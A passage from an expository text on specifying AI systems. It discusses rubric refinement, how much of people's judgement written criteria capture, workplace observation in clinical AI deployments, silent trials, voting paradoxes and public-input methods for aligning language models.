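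*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that starts from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading work, and tests it against several attempts at the same task. In the paper's invented example, someone asks for a Total column on one sheet of a sales workbook and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric requires the column, the right totals and no changes to other sheets. One attempt calculates the totals with formulas, so they update if a figure changes. A second pastes in the same numbers, which won't update. A third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

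The first two attempts get the same mark, although the user would surely prefer the formulas, so the rubric lacks a criterion. The third attempt's mark depends on whether the grader counts restyling as a change, so one criterion is ambiguous. Both faults are hard to spot by reading the rubric alone. RubricCraft looks for them by having one AI agent grade every attempt, another look for important differences that no criterion covers, and a third rewrite the rubric.

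Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 spreadsheet tasks. Its rubrics passed 29.5 percent of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook. This is not evidence that comparing attempts helps, because the system built these rubrics from one attempt at a time and had access to the differences between a correct solution and the original workbook. The rubrics also did about as well before any revision.

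The evidence for comparing attempts comes from a smaller test with outputs from three models. RubricCraft revised 29 rubrics, 20 of them for tasks where a single attempt had shown no need for revision. On the 27 tasks where coverage could be compared, the revised rubrics covered 48.6 percent of the corrections that the benchmark required, up from 38.5 percent. Revisions based on a single attempt brought no such gain. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 additional revisions and judged 11 helpful, four harmful and four neutral. They also concluded that the benchmark's solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks.

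One kind of harmful revision made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. This is the fitting problem again, and comparing attempts can't solve it, because comparison only reveals faults on which the attempts differ. If three models all leave out the previous evening's insulin because it is still recorded on a paper chart, nothing in their drafts will lead the hospital to the night nurse's warning.

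### How much of people's judgement can written criteria capture?

Someone may judge outputs consistently without being able to write down everything that affects their judgement, like the senior doctor who says that a letter "reads wrong". In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much written criteria leave out. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts and built 42 prediction tasks from them, covering software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

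The study used records of what people had already chosen, such as a conference accepting a paper, a jury awarding a prize or readers voting for a story. No one judged texts specifically for the study. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals of votes, likes and similar responses.

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of which texts people would prefer. The first uses only programs, which can check, for example, whether a software change makes a failing test pass. The second also has a language model score each text against written criteria, such as whether the message accompanying the change explains what changed and why. The third is a language model trained on the texts, people's preferences and the criteria scores, so it can also learn from examples what no written criterion covers.

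They measure each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the part of the shared judgement that the third predictor learns from examples but the second can't get from written criteria:

gap = AUC(examples) − AUC(criteria)

The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

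share = [AUC(criteria) − 0.5] / [AUC(examples) − 0.5]

For votes on short stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, the predictor with written criteria scored 0.665 and the one trained on examples scored 0.792. Measured from 0.5, the gain with written criteria was 57 percent of the gain from training on examples (0.165 compared with 0.292).

A gap could appear because the researchers had missed some good criteria. They searched for criteria with four automated methods and drew on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. On the story task, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665. Judging by the trend, the score would probably level off at 0.668.

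To put a limit on what the search had missed, they used a form of Good–Turing estimation. Let μ be the share of proposals in the last round of searching that were new, and G the improvement in AUC which that round brought. The undiscovered criteria should then add no more than about

G × μ/(1 − μ)

If the last round improved the score by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the limit would be 0.004 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.001. This assumes the search finds the more valuable criteria first, so Spangher and colleagues also calculate how valuable a single late discovery would have to be to close the gap. When they stopped seven searches early, at a total of 30 points, the formula's limit held every time. The assumption may be reasonable for what readers like in a story, but it would be dangerous for safety requirements such as the night nurse's warning, which came up only once.

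The gap could also be too large if the third predictor had learned irrelevant cues, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues and removed or corrected for them, which lowered the third predictor's score on the story task from 0.79 towards 0.73. Even if the true scores are 0.73 for examples and 0.668 for criteria, the gap is still 0.062, or 27 percent of the predictable preference. They also estimate that better wording would have improved the predictor with written criteria by at most 0.05 on any task, and an ideal judge by at most 0.031.

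Written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61 to 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic papers. Results also varied between tasks in the same field. The criteria missed as much as 28 percent on one software task and 26 percent on one mathematics task.

| What the predictors had to predict | Share that written criteria captured |
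|---|---|
| Experts' best-of lists of fiction | All of it |
| Votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of papers by a conference | 61% |
| Number of citations | 58% |
| Votes on short stories | 57% |

Criteria such as misdirection worked well for jokes, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be among the hardest texts to write criteria for. In fiction, criteria accounted for everything predictable in experts' choices but for little more than half of a crowd's preferences, so the gap depends on who is judging as well as on the kind of text.

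The gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would predict this, since a large community can share expectations that no member could list. However, no experiment varied the number of judges alone. Votes and citations also depend on which texts people come across, which is less of a problem when a jury reads every entry.

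Two people examined texts that scored well with the third predictor but not on the written criteria, to find out what the criteria were missing. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise, or a new idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to describe further. Novelty may be a different problem, because a judge who reads one text at a time can't tell whether it is new, however good the definition. Part of the gap may therefore come from the judge's lack of comparison texts, rather than from people's inability to state their criteria.

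### What happens when written criteria decide

The gap matters if it changes which text a system chooses. In 16 tasks, people had picked a text from a group, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of these tasks, the predictor trained on examples matched people's choices more often than the predictor with written criteria. When the two disagreed, the one trained on examples was right 4.4 times as often as the other about which academic paper would attract many citations, but only 1.4 times as often about which answer to a mathematics question was accepted.

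Spangher and colleagues also argue that the more a system emphasises written criteria, the more unwritten preferences it loses. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. To test the idea, they generated 18 texts for each prompt, added some human-written ones, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the text ranked highest by the example-trained predictor was at about the 70th percentile by written criteria. The text ranked highest by written criteria was only at about the 60th percentile in the example-trained predictor's ranking.

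For one prompt about a necromancer, the second predictor, which uses the written criteria, favoured a scene that was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The third predictor favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite marks. The example shows how a written list can steer a system towards one kind of story, but nobody asked human readers which they preferred. The method also explains part of the difference in percentiles, because the third predictor receives the scores for the written criteria, while the second receives nothing that the third learned from examples. Spangher and colleagues did not train a system on either predictor, so the loss of unwritten preferences remains a plausible hypothesis.

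The study is also of limited use to a hospital. It measures how people received texts rather than how they behave at work, so it gives no figure for what written rules would miss about breaking bad news or handing over a patient at the end of a shift. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have done better than the automated search. Spangher and colleagues claim only that the gap remains after they tested many other explanations, not that it is tacit knowledge.

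Popularity is also a poor guide to what stakeholders ought to want. Readers may like a surprise ending in a short story, but a family doctor doesn't want one in a discharge summary. Even professional approval can mislead. If the hospital trained a model on every letter its ward doctors had signed, the model would learn from some letters they had signed without reading.

### Putting examples in the specification

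People's criteria change when they see outputs, and even then may leave out part of a judgement, so a specification should pair each important criterion with examples that stakeholders have judged. Adding rules is not always a substitute for these examples. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement.

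At the hospital, a family doctor, a pharmacist and a patient could judge drafts together. An invented entry in the specification might look like this:

- Criterion: For each stopped medicine, the draft gives the reason and says whether the patient may take it again.
- Accepted: "Ramipril: stopped because your kidneys were injured. Do not take it. Your family doctor will repeat the blood test on 17 March and decide whether to restart it."
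- Rejected: "Ramipril: stopped because your kidneys were injured. You may restart it once they have recovered."

The rejected draft meets the criterion as written, since it gives a reason and says that the patient may take ramipril again. The panel rejects it because it leaves the patient to decide when his kidneys have recovered. The two drafts are otherwise alike, so a developer can easily see what the panel objected to. If the rejected draft had also been full of jargon, the developer might have thought the jargon was the problem.

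The team should write down the panel's reason and consider changing the criterion. It might require each draft to say who will decide about restarting the medicine and when. But a system that followed this strictly could invent a review date for a medicine that the patient must never take again. The panel accepts a third example that has no date: "Penicillin: stopped because it caused a serious allergic reaction. Do not take it again." The team therefore limits the new requirement to medicines that the patient might restart.

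Some examples should come from doctors' old letters and some from several models, so that the panel doesn't fit its standards to one system's typical output. The team should also collect new judgements whenever the hospital changes its model or instructions, because Shankar and colleagues warn that any change like this can cause the criteria to drift again. Corrections that doctors make before signing are another source of examples, but the team shouldn't treat an unchanged draft as approved.

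The hospital can check whether the examples help. The panel judges 40 further drafts and keeps its verdicts private. Doctors who are new to the hospital then judge the same drafts, some using only the written criteria and others using the criteria and the examples. If the first group agrees with the panel on an average of 28 drafts and the second on 35, the examples probably convey something that the criteria leave out. If the groups do equally well, either the criteria are already clear or the team has chosen poor examples. The team can run the same comparison on the AI assistant by giving it the specification once with the examples and once without.

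When panel members disagree, the team should record each verdict with its reasons, since a majority vote would hide that readers need different things from the same letter. For example, a patient may accept a draft because she can follow it, while the family doctor rejects it because he can't prescribe from it.

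## What does observing the work reveal that asking does not?

Workshops, interviews and panels collect what people say away from their work, so some requirements engineers also watch them work. The panel that judges draft summaries, for example, has time to read each one in a quiet room, while a doctor on the ward may read a draft between phone calls with the patient's taxi waiting.

Ethnography, a method from anthropology, means spending days or weeks among people at work and noting what they do and how they make sense of it. Contextual inquiry is more focused, with an analyst watching someone carry out a real task and asking about it during the task or right after it. In prototype observation, people try an early version of the system while the team notes what they do, what they ask and where they get stuck.

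What an analyst can learn depends on when they watch. Before the system exists, they can see tacit norms, check domain assumptions and find out who really does each job. For example, an analyst who follows a letter can see the ward clerk phone about "please chase". They can't yet see how staff would judge a letter written by the system.

Watching people use a prototype shows what they need to judge an output. If doctors keep leaving a draft to look up the latest kidney test, the draft should probably give that result next to any medicine it affects. But people who know they are testing something will probably read more carefully than they will after six months of use.

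Observing routine use shows how much people come to rely on the system, how they work around it, and how it affects people who never use it. The hospital might notice a doctor signing fifteen drafts in a minute, or nursing homes calling more often than before. By then, the system is already affecting patients.

### The cerebral palsy study

A Norwegian project combined watching the work with watching a prototype. Sporsem and colleagues followed a small team for 18 months as it turned an AI model into software for St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim. The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Its developers built it with 557 videos that researchers had collected over 17 years. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is one to two years old, but treatment helps more if it starts before six months.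 Nine in ten children in the screening programme don't have the condition, so an early answer would also spare many families a long wait.

The researchers conducted eight interviews with the developers and sat in on ten of their meetings. One researcher, wearing scrubs, also spent 73 hours in the clinic, where three clinicians were testing the system.

The developers expected clinicians to distrust a number given without explanation, so they asked what explanation the clinicians would want. The clinicians couldn't say, because they had no experience of such a system and were preoccupied with their real patients. Mock-ups didn't help. The team considered building several kinds of explanation and comparing them in a laboratory, but couldn't afford to.

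Instead, the team took a version with no explanations into the clinic and waited for questions. The head of the clinic allowed a trial with ten infants, and the team recruited nine. To limit any effect on the infants' care, the team could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

With infant 1, the system predicted a 1 percent risk. The clinicians had reached the same conclusion, so they shrugged and had no questions.

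Infant 2's case was more useful. The clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and Hanne, a specialist in cerebral palsy, had decided to see the child again in three months. The system again predicted 1 percent. This troubled her, and she asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" The developers concluded that she wanted to compare its prediction with her own judgement and didn't need to know how the model worked.

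The team then spent three days watching clinicians to find out how they compare judgements. In one case, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video that her two colleagues didn't see. She moved the video to the place she meant, and they watched ten seconds of it together. She played it again, pointing and making a questioning sound. After the third replay, both colleagues said they saw it too, and the three agreed on a follow-up, although nobody had put into words what they were seeing.

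The developers thought clinicians might settle a disagreement with the system in the same way. By the time infant 3 arrived, they had made a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window of the video. The clinicians were confident that this child was well, and the system's overall risk figure was 8 percent. Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1 percent. The graph rose near the end, so she and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and saw a clenched fist. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence. Hanne could now see a possible reason for the higher figure and decide how much weight to give it.

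The clinicians used the graph in much the same way with infants 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and broadly agreed with the system each time. The first serious disagreement was over infant 8, whose risk the system put at 76 percent and the clinicians had judged to be low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" Hanne said. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

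Sporsem and colleagues call the team's finding an "evaluative requirement", meaning that users must be able to examine an output and compare it with their own assessment. The developers had expected to need technical explanations of the model's inner workings. Several later said they had wanted such explanations themselves, because they felt responsible for the predictions, and had assumed the clinicians wanted them too.

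The study attributes the discovery to observation and says that interviews gave no useful results. That is partly right, since the developers got the idea for the graph from watching the three clinicians replay a video. But Hanne stated her need plainly as soon as she had a prediction she disagreed with, and an interviewer who had shown her the same prediction might have heard the same request. The questions that failed were general ones about an unfamiliar system, whereas Klünder's interviewees, who named many needs, had been using the software they were discussing. The study also doesn't report anyone asking the clinicians what happened the last time two of them disagreed about a video, and their answer might well have included the replays.

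The evidence comes from one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants, and only one infant's case led to a serious disagreement. It concerns trust and doesn't establish whether the graph led to better diagnoses or who was right about infant 8. Two of the paper's authors were also participants, although they did not collect the data. The university and hospital may profit from the system.

Trust in the system could even be misplaced, because the graph shows when the predicted risk rose but not why. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may read their own reasoning into the system and give its output too much weight. Hanne found a clenched fist where the graph rose, but something else may have caused the rise. Her reaction to infant 8 could have been healthy doubt or too much deference.

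A team could test for this with old videos of children whose diagnosis is now known. Some clinicians would see the real graph, and others would see one with its peaks moved to random places. If both groups found convincing signs at the peaks and trusted the system equally, the graph would be increasing their trust without giving them useful evidence. The team could also compare how many diagnoses each group got right.

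### What observation added in other workplaces

Watching the work can show that a team has the wrong user in mind. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) studied how a London hospital checks feeding tubes that run through the nose to the stomach. If a tube ends up in a lung, feeding the patient through it can be fatal, so staff usually confirm its position on a chest X-ray. The researchers wanted to know where AI could help. One researcher shadowed a junior doctor in intensive care for 47 hours over four shifts, including a night shift. She also reviewed patient records and interviewed 15 staff.

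The team had expected radiologists to be the main users. But an official X-ray report could take more than seven days, so doctors in intensive care read the X-rays themselves. Staff also said that reading the X-ray was rarely the hard part, and that delay was the bigger problem. For example, the image appears at once on the mobile X-ray machine, but doctors can't formally approve tube feeding until a radiographer has plugged the machine into the hospital's network. A warning about a misplaced tube would therefore be most useful on the machine or on the ward doctor's screen, and of little use in a radiologist's queue.

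It isn't clear how much of this came from observation. Thieme and colleagues used their observations mainly to put the interviews in context, and some interviewees answered frankly. One junior doctor said that if an X-ray wasn't urgent and the radiographers were about to change shift, he might leave it for the next team so that nobody had to stay late. This is a tacit norm, and he stated it when asked. Being on the ward did help the researcher recruit interviewees, and may have made them more willing to talk.

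Before approving a tube without an official report, doctors fill in a template with six questions about the X-ray. One of the junior doctors audited these written records and found that only 83 percent had every question answered. An observer would have had to watch many approvals to estimate that figure, and few doctors could have given it from memory.

Interviews are weakest when people have to predict their own behaviour. Some of the London doctors said they would always look at the X-ray themselves, whatever an AI system reported. Others worried that they would get lazy. Nobody could tell who was right, because the hospital had no such system.

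Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) could watch for this sort of change in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, a study of the first 12 months of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients at a North American hospital group. The study involved 42 staff, with 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15 percent faster, and administrators were pleased.

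In one session, the researchers watched a dosimetrist, a specialist who works out how to aim the radiation. She normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but now she often stopped at one or two after seeing the system's plan, and said, "It looks good enough." When the researchers asked her about this in an interview, she said she might be skipping some of her usual experimenting. They could ask about this specific change because they had observed it. If they had asked only whether she still worked as thoroughly, she might have simply said yes.

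The plans remained within acceptable limits, so the change was not necessarily harmful. But it suggests a requirement that nobody would have thought of from the speed figures, such as having dosimetrists sometimes plan without the system to keep their skills. A few staff had already started doing this on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without the system, and another ran a weekly bet, for a coffee, in which colleagues guessed the system's plan before seeing it.

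By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said that they had become slower at planning by hand. In a workshop exercise, a couple of them made a plan without the system and took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues call this exercise informal, and it is weak evidence of lost skill because there are no timed results from before the system arrived. When staff talked as a group about losing their instincts, they began to describe near misses that they had never connected with fading skills. Each person had known about an incident, but they saw a possible pattern only after hearing the others' stories.

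People can also report a good deal about a system after using it, even if nobody watches them. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 clinicians at a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Ten of them tried two language models that turned therapists' rough notes into formal records. They used each model for three weeks and gave interviews before and after the trial.

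Using the models revealed problems with a task that had looked easy on paper. One therapist found that when she wrote that a child was anxious, the model might write that the child "has anxiety". This was close to a diagnosis, which she said she couldn't make. Another said the models recorded her as having observed things a family had only reported. Both points belong in a specification, and the therapists could state them as soon as they had seen the mistakes.

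The interviews also showed that the tool had changed the work. Therapists' rough notes were often a few words or symbols to jog their memory, and some therapists kept none. Because they doubted that a model could use such notes, several wrote fuller ones for it, and some wrote almost the whole record before asking the model to produce it. One estimated that she had bypassed the tool 50 to 75 percent of the time. A newer model might not make the mistake about anxiety, but therapists who didn't trust it could still spend time writing extra notes for it. An observer could have timed this extra writing, which the interviews could not measure reliably.

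Two older studies show what happens when designers rely on an idealised picture of the work. In 2019, clinics in a rural district near Beijing introduced a system that suggested diagnoses and treatments. Six months later, Wang, Wang and colleagues spent ten days in six of the clinics, four to six hours a day, and interviewed 22 clinicians for *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China* (2021).

The system's designers had followed the textbook order, in which a doctor asks about symptoms, records them, makes a diagnosis, records it, then chooses a treatment and records that. This takes at least ten minutes per patient. A doctor who saw 75 patients a day, as one participant described, would need at least twelve and a half hours. In practice, doctors talked, typed and decided at the same time and finished in two to four minutes. They hardly ever used the feature that took them through about 50 screening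 questions. The system also recommended scans that the clinics had no equipment for and medicines that their pharmacies didn't stock.

The doctors could explain all of this when asked, so it is evidence for consulting users by any method. Other details are easier to notice on site. The researchers were surprised to see that a few doctors didn't know about some of the system's features, a gap those doctors could hardly have reported. They also photographed a sign telling patients to use their own insurance cards, because some patients borrowed cards with better cover. If a doctor opened the record linked to a borrowed card, the system could base its suggestions on another person's medical history.

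Google had a similar experience in Thailand with an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The system was designed to reject poor photographs, a sensible precaution in a laboratory. Whoever set the threshold had made a domain assumption about the lighting, but many clinics couldn't darken their rooms properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images. Patients could then face a trip to a specialist even when the nurse saw nothing wrong.

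### Silent trials

A hospital may run a silent trial to see how a system performs on real cases before anyone depends on it. The system runs on live cases, but its output doesn't affect decisions. The team stores each output and later compares it with what staff decided or what happened to the patient.

Suppose the hospital tries this with 600 discharges. Doctors write their summaries as usual, and the AI assistant produces a second version that the ward never sees. A pharmacist then compares the lists of medicines. In 15 cases only the assistant's list is wrong, and in nine cases only the doctor's is. The team also learns how often the assistant fails to produce a draft, and whether it does worse at weekends or for patients with many medicines. These are ordinary cases taken in the order they arrive, so they are more realistic than a set of examples that somebody has chosen.

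The hospital still can't tell whether the assistant would make patients safer. That depends on the share of its mistakes that doctors would catch before signing, which we can call c. If doctors add no new mistakes, the number that reach patients is

15 × (1 − c)

Nine mistakes get through at present. With the assistant, three would get through if doctors caught 80 percent of its mistakes, and twelve if they caught 20 percent. The assistant does better than the doctors' own letters only if doctors catch more than 40 percent. A silent trial can't measure the share they would catch, because doctors don't see the drafts.

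The comparison also can't show what other people would do with the output. If the assistant changes "please chase" to "follow-up recommended", nobody finds out that the clerk wouldn't have phoned, because she never receives the assistant's version. The comparison also misses mistakes that both versions share, such as leaving out insulin that is still on a paper chart.

Keeping a trial silent can be difficult. If the pharmacist notices that a doctor's letter leaves out a dangerous allergy and the assistant's draft includes it, she has to phone the ward. The team should agree on this beforehand and count the letter as it was before her call. The Norwegian team came close to a silent trial by showing clinicians the predictions only after the treatment decision. But after seeing infant 8's prediction, the clinicians assessed the child again and planned to watch more closely.

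A sensible next step is to let a few doctors use the drafts while a pharmacist rechecks every letter before it leaves the hospital. This would give an estimate of c, although doctors may be more or less careful if they know about the second check. The hospital would need to repeat the measurement after some months, when doctors are used to the drafts.

### Objections to observation

People may change their behaviour when someone is watching. A doctor who usually signs drafts unread will probably read them if an analyst is sitting beside her. Researchers try to reduce this effect by staying long enough for people to get used to them. Clinicians in the radiation study at first saw the researchers as representatives of a technology that might replace them, so the team spent months helping with other projects to earn their trust. Time and trust may not be enough when people have a shortcut to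 hide. Signing times in the hospital's records are better evidence, because the doctors signed with no analyst in the room.

Researchers can also influence what people notice. Throughout the year, Ehsan and colleagues held workshops on staff's changing relationship with the system, and they added a feature that showed who had altered a plan, when and why. Someone who regularly discusses fading skills may become quicker to see signs of them, so the study is better evidence that skills can fade than of how common this is.

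Fieldwork takes time, but the difference between it and interviewing is smaller than it seems. The fieldwork in the Norwegian clinic took 73 hours, not including analysis, while one of Griffin and Hauser's companies spent 250 hours on thirty interviews. A more serious problem is that the results of fieldwork are local. Even within the London hospital, junior doctors in intensive care could approve a feeding tube from an X-ray but those in stroke care could not, so a warning designed around one ward would go to the wrong person on the other.

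Interviews in intensive care alone would have had the same weakness, so the remedy is to visit more places. The discharge team might spend one night on a ward, one Monday morning with the clerk and one afternoon at a nursing home. Rare failures will seldom happen during a few short visits, so the team needs other ways to look for them.

Observers also have to interpret what they see. The Norwegian developers believed that the three clinicians had used tacit knowledge to reach agreement, but the two doubters may have given in to a persistent colleague. Both explanations fit the replays, the questioning sounds and the nods. Sporsem and colleagues presented their findings to the clinicians and developers to correct misunderstandings. This is worth doing, but people may not recognise or admit that they gave in. A better check would be to have each clinician write down a judgement alone, before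 and after the replays, and compare these judgements with the eventual diagnosis.

Current practice may be unfair or unsafe, so an observed norm is only a candidate for a requirement. Leaving an X-ray for the next shift is considerate to a tired radiographer, but it can keep a patient waiting for food. If an AI system learned to schedule X-rays from past records, it could learn this habit without anyone approving it. One London doctor thought the hospital's checks on feeding tubes were excessive. She had worked elsewhere with colleagues who blew air down the tube, listened for it in the stomach and wrote nothing down. An observer there would have recorded a norm that the London hospital's policy doesn't accept.

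The team should therefore write down who follows a norm, what purpose it serves and who it could harm. It can then show this record to the people concerned, including patients, before adding anything to the specification. Staff may decide to keep, change or forbid the norm, a choice they might not have known they had without the observation.

Finally, a new system changes the practice that the team observed. A developer who had studied the Ontario therapists' notes before the pilot would have designed for brief, private reminders, and then received long notes written for a machine. Findings from any early study, including interviews about current practice, may therefore no longer hold after the launch. The team can date each observation and go back once the system is running. At the hospital, someone should follow another letter along the same route once the assistant is in use, and check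 whether the clerk still phones.

### What each method found

None of these studies compared the number of requirements that observers and interviewers found when working separately in the same workplace. The Norwegian study comes closest, but its team questioned clinicians before they had used the system and observed them afterwards, so both the method and the clinicians' experience changed.

| Study | Observation | Interviews | Workshops | Direct comparison? |
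|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sporsem and colleagues, cerebral palsy | Clinicians settled a disagreement by replaying video; a prototype prompted Hanne's request | Early questions gave no usable answer; Hanne later explained why the graph helped | None reported | Partial: asked first, watched later with a prototype |
| Thieme and colleagues, feeding tubes | Background on ward routines and record-keeping | Delays were a bigger problem than misread X-rays; non-urgent X-rays might wait for the next shift | None reported | No |
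| Ehsan and colleagues, radiation planning | A dosimetrist made fewer plans by hand | She explained why; others said they had become slower | Staff linked near misses to fading skills | No |
| Kupferschmidt and colleagues, clinical notes | None | "Anxious" became "has anxiety"; therapists wrote extra notes for the tool | None to collect requirements | No |
| Wang and colleagues, rural clinics | Some doctors didn't know about certain features | Doctors had no time for the screening questions and worried about who was accountable | None reported | No |

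## Can stakeholders settle value trade-offs in advance?

The hospital can interview its staff, watch them work and have them judge drafts, and may then know what each group wants from a discharge summary. It still has to decide what the AI assistant should do when those wants conflict. This is easy to overlook in a workshop. If a facilitator asks whether a summary should be brief, complete and readable, everyone will agree to all three, because the question doesn't require them to give up one for another.

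A woman with kidney damage goes home with eleven changes to her medicines. A brief draft lists the changes in clinical shorthand on half a page. A complete draft, also in shorthand, adds the reason and the blood results behind each change and takes three pages. A readable draft explains the changes in plain words over two pages but leaves out the blood results. Everyone still values brevity, completeness and readability, but the hospital can send only one draft.

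### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose the three main groups rank the drafts like this.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctors | Brief | Complete | Readable |
| Family doctors | Complete | Readable | Brief |
| Patients | Readable | Brief | Complete |

Ward doctors have to check the draft before they sign it, and they check shorthand faster than prose. Family doctors need the blood results, and they rank the half-page version last because it gives no reasons. Patients want plain words, but if they must have shorthand, they would rather take half a page of it to a pharmacist than three pages.

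If each group has one vote, the brief draft beats the complete one, because ward doctors and patients prefer it. The complete draft beats the readable one, because ward doctors and family doctors prefer it. The readable draft beats the brief one, because family doctors and patients prefer it. Each draft therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

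A facilitator who held two votes in a row might never notice that the groups' preferences form a cycle. If the groups chose between the brief and complete drafts, and then between the winner and the readable draft, the readable draft would win. Whichever draft is left out of the first vote wins the second, so whoever chooses the order of the votes decides the result. Giving each group 100 points to distribute among the drafts could produce a winner, but only by assuming that 40 points from a patient express as much concern as 40 from a ward doctor.

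The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a rule has to turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking without cycles. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- The rule works whatever rankings people bring to it.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
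- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

No rule meets all four conditions. For example, a rule might give a draft two points for each first place and one for each second. If three people rank the drafts in the order brief, complete, readable, and two rank them complete, readable, brief, then complete beats brief by seven points to six. Without the readable draft, which nobody ranked first, brief wins by three people to two. Including the readable draft therefore changes the choice between the other two, which breaks the third condition.

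Despite Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid cycles when the options lie along a single line and each stakeholder group likes them less the further they are from its favourite. For example, if the only dispute were about length, and ward doctors wanted one page, patients two and family doctors three, two pages would beat either alternative. It therefore helps to ask whether a dispute is about one thing or several.

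The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, quote the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded that group decisions need a broader base of information. The hospital could ask why each group ranks the drafts as it does. It might then find that it can send the patient a plain page and the family doctor the full results. But the ward doctors, who wanted brevity, would then have two documents to check.

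### What the public has told AI developers

Developers of language models have tried to collect values from much larger groups. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model on principles written by the public. A sample of 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and anything irrelevant, offensive or unintelligible.

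The researchers then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that would agree with it:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement accepted by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.72 and just miss it.

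About half of the ideas in the resulting principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address conflicts between principles and left those trade-offs to the model.

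The method also makes it hard for statements about trade-offs to be adopted. People vote on one statement at a time, so they can accept "brief", "complete" and "readable" in turn. A statement that names a sacrifice, such as "The summary should be complete even if it takes ten minutes to check", would probably lose the ward doctors' support and miss the cutoff. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that Polis favours vague statements, and quote one it produced, "The AI should always do the right thing."

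In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) separated what people want from how to achieve it. About 600 Americans, in two rounds of roughly 300, helped set objectives for how a model should answer mental-health questions. Seven mental-health experts refined the objectives between the rounds and then wrote rules for achieving them. Public support for the objectives was 96 to 98 percent. When an earlier process asked the public to approve a policy for a model's behaviour on the same subject, support was 76 percent. The team suspects that objectives are easier to agree on than policies.

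That is plausible, but part of the reason may be that choosing objectives postpones the hard choices. Here the researchers made those choices with a formula. Experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective, and the researchers averaged the results to decide how much the rule should count. Suppose every expert thinks that a rule to give a crisis number in each answer will help keep users safe (+1), and half think it will make users feel less listened to (−0.5). The average is 0.25, so the rule counts in favour of an answer. This treats the two objectives as equally important, which nobody had voted for. Konya and colleagues leave conflicts in what the public wants to future work.

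Asking about cases brings conflicts out more easily. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight focus groups in the United States with 44 people from four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants rated sample conversations with a chatbot, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. The researchers chose conversations that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot told them they no longer counted as underprivileged. One participant would have preferred the chatbot to admit it couldn't tell and refer the user to someone who could.

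Several participants also put one value ahead of another, saying that politeness should never come at the expense of truth. But the researchers then turned the comments into 38 general rules, ten of them about impartiality, and a list of rules does not show which one should give way when two conflict. The hospital should therefore keep the cases as well as the rules.

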